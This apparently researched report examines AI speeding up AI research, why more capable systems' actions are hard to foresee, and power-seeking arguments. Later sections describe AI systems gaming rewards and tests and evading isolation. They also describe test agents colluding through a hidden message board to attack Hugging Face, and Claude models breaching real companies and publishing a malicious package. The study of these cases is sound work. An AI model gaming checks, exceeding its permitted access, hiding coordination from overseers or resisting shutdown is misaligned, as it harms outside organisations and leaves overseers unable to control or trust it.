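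Anthropic's estimates then moved closer to METR's. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card, the technical document published with Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. In the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, the estimate was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

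The remaining disagreement is partly about what to count. Anthropic asked whether AI had caused a lasting doubling of its overall progress, whereas METR's figure of 1.9 includes acceleration from every cause and covers only tasks with clear answers. If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. So Anthropic could accept all of METR's numbers and still say that AI had not doubled its progress.

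The size of the measured speedup also depends on the comparison period. Anthropic's policy, as Cotra explains, compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. METR compares current progress with Anthropic's earlier growth, which METR says may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. A slow starting period makes any later acceleration look larger.

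### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude models did the rating, so the result depends on how well they judge work that is partly their own. The index also doesn't measure how much the work contributes to a better model. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects but produce much less than a quarter of the progress if people kept the most important projects for themselves.

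Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with only early signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. On Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model scored 62.8%, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The trend is upward but uneven.

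Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest of the work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was. But companies have good reason to automate the easy parts first, so automation could slow.

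A small experiment suggests that research judgement might be harder for AI than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But the result fits Anthropic's observation in April, quoted by Kwa, that the gains were more in carrying out engineering work than in research judgement.

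### Why faster work does not mean equally fast progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR found in an experiment in early 2025. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use AI. Kwa recalls that the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with much better tools, so AI is unlikely to slow them down, but they could still be overestimating the gain.

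METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic was using that survey to argue that the risk was low, so weak surveys can mislead in either direction.

Even if the answer of 12 were exactly right, the company's models would not improve 12 times as fast. The reason is Amdahl's law, which is the general form of the bottleneck arithmetic in Thorstad's objection:

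speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that people's work takes up 60% of the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for experiments and training runs takes up the other 40%. If people work 12 times as fast, the whole process takes 0.4 + 0.6/12 = 0.45 of the original time, so it becomes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if their work took no time, the process would be only 2.5 times as fast. Each employee can therefore work twelve times as fast while the company improves its models only about twice as fast.

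The amount of code is a more objective measure than a poll, but it has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated what this implies for research output, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps them with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research output per person.

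Kwa concludes that code must partly substitute for other work, such as deciding what to test, because researchers produced eight times as much code. Coding used to take half their time, so even instant coding would only have let them double their other work. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they would then have needed only twice as much code. He finds that his estimate stays close to 2.8 for a wide range of assumptions about how well code substitutes for other work.

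The weakest assumption in this estimate is that the new code is as useful as the old. AI systems tend to write longer programs for the same job, and people ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa says his METR colleague Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's rough central guess is that AI-assisted code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, which would reduce the gain per researcher to about 2.1. Another colleague, Nate Rush, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and a gain of only 1.6.

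Kwa's own best estimate of the labour speed-up per researcher is about 2.5 times. Research also depends on compute, so he uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that raises the labour speed-up to the power 0.55 to give the overall speed-up. Research is then about 1.7 times as fast using Kwa's estimate and about 1.3 times as fast using Rush's estimate of 1.6. Both results are within METR's range, but they describe the spring and leave out any help from AI with work other than coding.

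### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam thinks that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He uses data published by OpenAI and Google on how often their AI systems succeed at real internal tasks of different lengths. Researchers summarise such data as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a system completes at a given success rate. Naam estimates that the time horizon for 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

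On METR's tests, the horizon at the same success rate had reached four hours by early 2026. Naam calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are now 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

Part of the difference arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist in the field might finish up to ten times sooner. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a gap of at least threefold at OpenAI, and it doesn't explain the slow growth there. Many benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic way to check the answer, which a lot of real research lacks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for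 AI research are getting harder to measure.

Naam's data are a strong reason to doubt that AI systems can run long research projects alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that they speed up research. A researcher who gives AI dozens of ten-minute jobs a day may work much faster, as long as checking the results takes less time than doing the jobs. That would fit METR's finding that the gains at Anthropic come mainly from assistance. Naam's figures are also not direct evidence about Anthropic, which has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

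### Does the speed-up compound?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and has not seen the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that.

Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the pace doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is three times their previous rate. Her own range is two to three times, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it comes from AI.

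Cotra also assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. To make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, AI must make researchers four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more help over time to keep the same pace. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but METR gives those polls very little weight.

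The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's estimate with all developers included, then by the same arithmetic algorithms must improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers must work about 3.2 times as fast, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's estimate for the spring is not far below that. A tenfold gain by October would mean either that the effect grew very quickly over the summer or that AI had helped with much more than coding.

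Cotra then considers what happens if each new model speeds researchers up further. What she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, that gains on well-specified tasks carry over to the rest of research, and that the extra help continues to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The returns to research, r, describe this last condition.

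Progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate. If Anthropic's progress stayed at twice the old pace, the next three years would bring six years' worth. If the pace instead doubled each year, from twice the old pace to four and then eight times, those three years would bring fourteen years' worth. Cotra's own point about harder ideas implies that AI would have to help more and more just to keep the pace doubled. AI could therefore keep getting more useful to researchers without speeding progress up any further.

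There is much less evidence on whether the speed-up compounds than there is for the speed-up itself. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, and it saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. But it also says that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and that it is not confident in its current view. OpenAI's slowly growing time horizon is evidence against compounding, because the speed-up can't compound for long unless AI takes over more of the work that still needs people.

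The public index data show only one change of pace, in late 2025. dprkay estimates that the index has risen by about 29 points a year since then, which would put the earlier rate at about 15. If AI's help only keeps up with the growing difficulty of research, the index should keep rising by about 29 points a year. If the speed-up compounds as quickly as in Cotra's extrapolation, the index should rise far faster than that before the end of 2027.

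## Why might the actions of a more capable system be impossible to foresee?

A faster pace would leave developers less time to study each system, but even with plenty of time they might be unable to predict what a more capable one would do. The fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem when he submitted a story about a person with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". A novelist can describe a general as brilliant, but would have to be an equally good strategist to invent the general's winning plan.

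The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they can't have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would choose moves that led towards a win. As a chess program gets better, a weaker player becomes less able to predict its next move and more confident that it will win.

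This unpredictability differs from that of dice. Suppose a chess player estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A very surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas the same move by Deep Blue is bad news for the player, because the program has probably found something the player missed.

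The argument has limits. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn to play perfectly, so no program can surprise an expert with a better move. More importantly, Deep Blue's programmers could predict the outcome only because they knew its goal, which they had written into the program as a definition of winning. Nobody writes a language model's goals into it this way. If people don't know a system's goals, they may be unable to predict either its actions or the outcome.

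### Move 37

The best-known example of a surprising move comes from Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised the commentators, and almost all of them said that no human would have played it (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He lost that game and the match, four games to one.

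Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a program in which one part suggested moves, another estimated who would win, and a search looked ahead through possible continuations. AlphaGo learned first from thousands of games between human experts and then from playing against versions of itself. When the engineers examined its calculations, they found that it had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. It could still choose the move because the search aimed at winning, not at imitating people.

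Two games later, Lee, the weaker player, surprised AlphaGo with a move that Google DeepMind also puts at one in 10,000, and it helped him win his only game of the match. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* similarly argues that an AI less capable than people overall can still surprise them if it searches among options they find hard to explore. A surprising action is therefore weak evidence that a system is cleverer than the people watching it.

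Surprising moves are also unusually safe in Go, because the rules are fixed, AlphaGo was rewarded only for winning, and even the strangest move only places a stone on a board.

### Options, goals and changing circumstances

Outside a game, a system may surprise people because it considers options that never occurred to them. People can miss these options even when they know the relevant science. Conitzer imagines an alien that can predict the result of every experiment in ordinary mechanics but has so little feel for the subject that it never thinks of the wheel. He suggests that humans might be in a similar position with quantum physics, able to predict experiments but unaware of much of what the theory makes possible.

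Conitzer distinguishes between a system that acts in the physical world but reasons in terms people can follow, and one that uses concepts people can't grasp at all. With the second kind, asking people for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. He doesn't know how anyone would establish which kind of system recursive self-improvement would produce, and he thinks researchers lack a clear framework even for discussing the question.

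A system can also surprise people because its goal differs from the one they intended. The difference may stay hidden until a new option appears. Suppose a company gives an AI system the goal of minimising recorded customer complaints. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Complaints recorded per week | Unhappy customers per week |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | 400 |
| Answer emails faster | 70 | 300 |
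| Correct the billing errors | 40 | 150 |
| Remove the complaints form from the website | 5 | 450 |

If the system can only answer emails and correct bills, it will correct the bills, which is also the best choice for customers. If it later learns how to edit the website, it will remove the form. Its goal and its way of choosing will not have changed. The company could have watched it correct bills for years without learning anything about this danger, because a system that really aimed at happy customers would have done the same.

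The company could forbid the system from removing the form, but only if somebody thought of that action first. A more capable system has more options, so there are more actions to forbid, and people are less able to list them. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a biological parallel. A taste for sweet and fatty food used to lead people to a good diet, until they became capable of inventing junk food.

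In the complaints example, the company chose a bad measure. MIRI thinks a deeper problem is that training may not give a system the goal that the developers' measure describes, just as evolution selected people for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar. The developers would then have to predict the consequences of a goal they did not choose and could not read from the model's numerical values.

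Finally, a system's behaviour can change when the system or its situation changes. Further training alters a model, and a successor is a different model, so years of experience with one system may reveal little about the next. Tests may also be a poor guide to later behaviour if the system can tell it is being tested. MIRI compares such tests to checking whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

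Having AI do the checking would not remove the difficulty. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an agent that designs a more capable successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. In recursive self-improvement, each generation would face this problem with the next. Conitzer adds that if AI took over AI safety research, the last part of that research people did themselves would be building the system that takes over. They would have to get it right without a clear picture of what might go wrong.

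### Can anyone prove that AI is unpredictable?

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns Vinge's point into a short proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

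The proof is about predicting a system's actions precisely and consistently, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than guessing. For example, a weak chess player can often see that a champion is about to capture an undefended queen, even if they can't predict the rest of the game. Similarly, someone might correctly predict that a system will not copy itself to another company's computers, even if they can't predict how it will prove a theorem.

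The proof also assumes that the person works unaided. Anyone with a second copy of Deep Blue could have predicted its moves by giving the copy the same position and letting it calculate for the same time. That method is less useful for a system that acts in the world, because its later actions depend on events that haven't happened yet and so can't be given to the copy.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use a theorem about the limits of computers instead. Some programs eventually stop, and others run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues has four steps:

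1. Suppose there were a perfect checker that could take any program and input and decide whether running them would harm humans.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can do no harm, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms humans if T eventually stops, and never does so if T runs forever.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can be no such checker.

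They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program. If so, they argue, no procedure could be guaranteed to block its harmful actions and allow the rest.

The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that works for *every* program. It doesn't show that there is a particular program nobody can check. For any single program and input, either a trivial checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is right. The hard part is finding out which, and Turing's theorem does not establish that this is impossible in any given case.

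The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this objection soon after the paper appeared. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which is easy to predict. Similarly, nobody can write a procedure that proves or disproves every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. The problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary, so engineers could design a very capable system that didn't run them.

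Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that engineers can already prove certain restricted programs correct, including some that schedule trains. But they think the same restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics or poverty, because it would have to take in the state of the whole world. That worry is reasonable, but it is not part of their mathematical proof. They also allow that an imperfect checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate, as long as it is above zero. Engineers accept such error rates in bridges and aircraft.

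A checker could also avoid the theorem by allowing only the actions it could prove harmless. It would never let a harmful action through, but it would also block many harmless ones. The amount of useful work the system could still do would depend on the system, and nobody knows how to prove much of interest about language models. CSER itself warns that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences. This practical difficulty is therefore the main reason to worry about unforeseen actions, and the impossibility theorems add little to it.

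### What people might still predict

A superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, since people could at least use physics to rule some things out. Bostrom suggested that if several superintelligences competed, people might be able to use economics to predict some of their behaviour. People can also predict the broad behaviour of some physical processes even when they can't predict the details without a simulation.

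The most influential proposal is that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. An intermediate goal that helps with many different final goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, is called a *convergent instrumental goal*. In an example from Arbital, an engineer finds an enormous alien machine with cables that carry electricity efficiently from one part to another. Even without knowing the machine's purpose, the engineer could guess that it needed energy for something.

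In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off and try to acquire more resources, because both would help it win more games. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His list of such goals consists of self-preservation, keeping final goals unchanged, improving one's own intelligence, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

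If this is right, people can sometimes foresee the type of action a more capable system will take, but not the specific action. An *unforeseen action* is one that the system's developers did not anticipate, even if they expected actions of that kind. For example, they might expect a system to seek more computing power but be surprised by how it does so. Predicting the type is still useful, because developers can guard computing power without knowing how a system would try to obtain it.

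Turner and colleagues made the idea precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model the world as a finite set of states, where the agent's action in each state determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal agent chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. Roughly, the *power* of a state is the reward an optimal agent could collect starting from it, averaged over many possible reward functions.

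In a simple example, an agent does better by avoiding shutdown under most assignments of rewards. Suppose the agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Only the final state counts, and each of the four has a different reward. Being off is best in 6 of the 24 ways to assign those rewards, and staying on is better in the other 18. With 99 alternatives to being off instead of three, staying on would be better in 99% of the assignments.

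Staying on is usually better for the agent in this example only because it keeps more outcomes within reach, not because the agent wants to survive. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. When one action leads to more options than another, including all of the other's options or an equivalent set, it is optimal for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent chooses perfectly and knows exactly which state it is in and how its actions affect the world. "Most" also means most of the possible assignments of rewards, counted equally, but developers don't choose a system's goals at random. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Yampolskiy's claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals is therefore much stronger than their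 result. In a 2022 follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and a co-author dropped the assumption of perfect choice, but they still count over possible settings of the system rather than those that training would actually produce.

### Would a capable system really seek power?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, and make choices that give it more choices later. He found no tendency towards the rest of the list, including acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

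One reply is that the goals of real systems won't be random. MIRI argues that companies are deliberately training AI to finish long, difficult tasks, which requires a system to keep working towards a result and find ways around obstacles. If the task is to move a ball up a hill, a person who tries to stop the system is an obstacle, just as a wall is. More resources and more time running help with most tasks of this kind, even if they would not help with most random desires.

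This is a fair answer to Gallow, but it changes the kind of evidence needed. The claim is now about what training produces. Training could also make a system more willing to stop when someone asks, and developers try to reward that too. Finding out whether they succeed takes experiments and experience, because no theorem about possible goals can settle it.

Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that an agent might benefit from a bit more power without benefiting from so much that humanity loses control. For example, a system that books flights might benefit from a larger budget but have little reason to take over the airline. In the theorem, power means having more options, and a system could keep its options open without taking any away from people.

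The usual reply is that people threaten a misaligned system's goals. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, Ord argues that people would predictably try to switch such a system off or change its goals, so it would have a reason to hide its intentions and then take control from them. That is a real motive for a system with open-ended goals and a good chance of success. The motive is much weaker for a system that has a small task and a deadline, or that could get what it needs more easily through trade.

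Yann LeCun, who helped develop the learning methods that modern AI uses, rejects the idea that AI would have such drives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In their view, humans have that urge and a survival instinct because they evolved, and AI, which did not evolve, would have neither unless somebody built them in.

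LeCun is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce an instinct for self-preservation, but convergent instrumental goals don't require one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no fear of death. Ord makes the same argument about a system that maximises reward, since it can't collect any once it is off.

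LeCun answered Russell in an online debate in 2019. He said that the robot's reason to stay on disappears once the coffee arrives, and that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He therefore accepts that a badly designed goal could have this effect, but disagrees with Russell about how hard it is to design a good one. The complaints example suggests that he is too optimistic. A safeguard is another measure that people have to write down or teach through training, and it can fail in the same way when the system finds an option nobody considered. LeCun's argument is strongest for limited tasks, since a robot that only has to fetch one coffee would gain little from acquiring power.

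### Does unpredictable mean harmful?

Many unpredictable things are harmless. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts calculated that nobody, however intelligent, could predict the path of a pinball for more than 12 bounces, even if they knew its starting position to within the width of an atom (Heninger, 2023). The best chess programs are also unpredictable, but as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes, they generally do nothing except play chess.

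An unforeseen action can be harmful because the system is misaligned or makes a bad mistake, if it can also affect something that matters. More capability makes simple mistakes less likely, but it also makes the system more likely to achieve its goal, which is very bad if the goal is wrong.

Unpredictability removes a safeguard, because people can't approve a system's actions in advance if they can't list them. They could still review each action as the system proposes it, but a careful Go expert reviewing move 37 might well have rejected it as a mistake. Reviewers would lose much of the benefit of a more capable system if they blocked every unfamiliar action, but approving them all would defeat the purpose of the review.

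Conitzer suspects that most reviewers would defer to the machine. He points to judges in bail hearings, who already tend to go along with fairly simple programs that label a defendant "high-risk". Those judges know their field well and usually decide one case at a time. People supervising a system that designs its own successors would have to judge much less familiar proposals, probably much faster.

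## Have real AI systems done harmful things their developers did not foresee?

Programs surprised their developers long before language models existed, usually without harming anyone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects stories from researchers who breed programs by keeping the ones that score best and making random changes to them. Karl Sims, for example, rewarded simulated creatures for moving quickly and hoped they would evolve to walk, but some became tall, stiff towers that gained speed by falling over.

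Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted, so they passed it and then copied quickly everywhere else. This required no planning by the programs, since those that happened to behave differently during the test survived.

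Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind keep a list of similar cases, which they call *specification gaming* because the system satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The arm turned the red brick upside down instead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to collect the same targets repeatedly without finishing the course.

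*Reward hacking* is the same problem in training and testing, where a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. After so many examples, this type of behaviour is no longer unforeseen, although the particular trick still tends to surprise people. The early tricks did no harm because they happened inside simulations and games.

### Can one bad habit lead to others?

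Engineers could stop each of these tricks separately by improving the measure, but two experiments published in 2025 suggest that the damage can spread further.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o model extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security weakness. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans.

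Similar training didn't have this effect when the requests explained that the user needed insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code was not enough to cause it by itself. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. Betley and colleagues had not been looking for this, so even the type of behaviour was unforeseen. But the model only produced offensive or dangerous text, and OpenAI researchers later found that training on a few hundred good examples could reverse the effect.

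In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary reward hacking could do similar damage. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time.

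When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, even though it kept cheating. As with the insecure code, the effect depended on what the behaviour implied. The researchers had made cheating unusually likely, so the 12% figure can't be used to estimate how often a commercial model would sabotage anything. But the experiment does show that rewarding one kind of misbehaviour can produce others that developers never tested for.

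OpenAI may have seen something similar by accident. While training the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI unknowingly rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which it thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because there was no otherwise identical model, trained without the cheating, to compare it with.

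### The attack on Hugging Face

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during tests run by or for OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. All the tests measured hacking skill, and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see everything the models could do.

| Incident | Attack on outsiders began | Testers identified it | Problem with the test |
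|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Some tasks were impossible, and the isolation had unknown flaws |
| Anthropic's first three disclosed breaches | April or later | 24 July | Internet access was open by mistake |
| Anthropic's fourth disclosed breach | January | August or early September | Internet access was open by mistake |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | Internet access was open on purpose, but some instructions were wrong |

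Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible.

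Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

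Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. The agents did not need to steal the answers, because they had worked out how to produce the flags within hours. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag and to fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed, and the attack gained them nothing.

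Developers had good reason to expect cheating. According to The Decoder, METR had recently documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies. But OpenAI had not foreseen that hundreds of agents with different tasks would organise themselves into one project. Some agents assigned work to others, and some took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the others useful information. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training that rewarded agents for working in teams.

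By the time of the attack, OpenAI had missed several warning signs. In late May, more than six weeks earlier, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the shared software service, and OpenAI's security staff repaired it and let testing resume. The people in charge of the repair did not know about the message board and erased it by accident, but agents built a new one within days.

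Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

The impossible tasks clearly contributed, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. The agents got out by exploiting weaknesses that nobody had known about, not because OpenAI had simply left the internet connection open, so a more careful check of the settings might not have stopped them.

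### The breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside company that built the tests. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

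In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but continued, in some runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A third model, an internal research version, attacked an unrelated company but stopped when it realised the company was real.

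Anthropic first explained these as mostly operational failures, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated and seemed to believe it. Six weeks later, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed a fourth breach and withdrew that explanation. It said the company had been too confident in judging what the models believed only from what they wrote.

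The change followed experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the recorded run, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that had not been working on the task were much more likely to conclude from the same evidence that the systems were real.

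Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Early in the run, for example, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the actual year. The research model that stopped also looks less reassuring than it first did, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

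Anthropic had reported milder versions of this behaviour in earlier models, but its pre-release checks did not show that Mythos 5 would go this far. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

The victim organisations did not raise the alarm either, and the first two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's initial search missed the fourth breach, which went undetected for about seven months. A later scan of roughly 481 million records found no other case as serious as these four.

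### The UK government's test

AISI's case is different because internet access was deliberate. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

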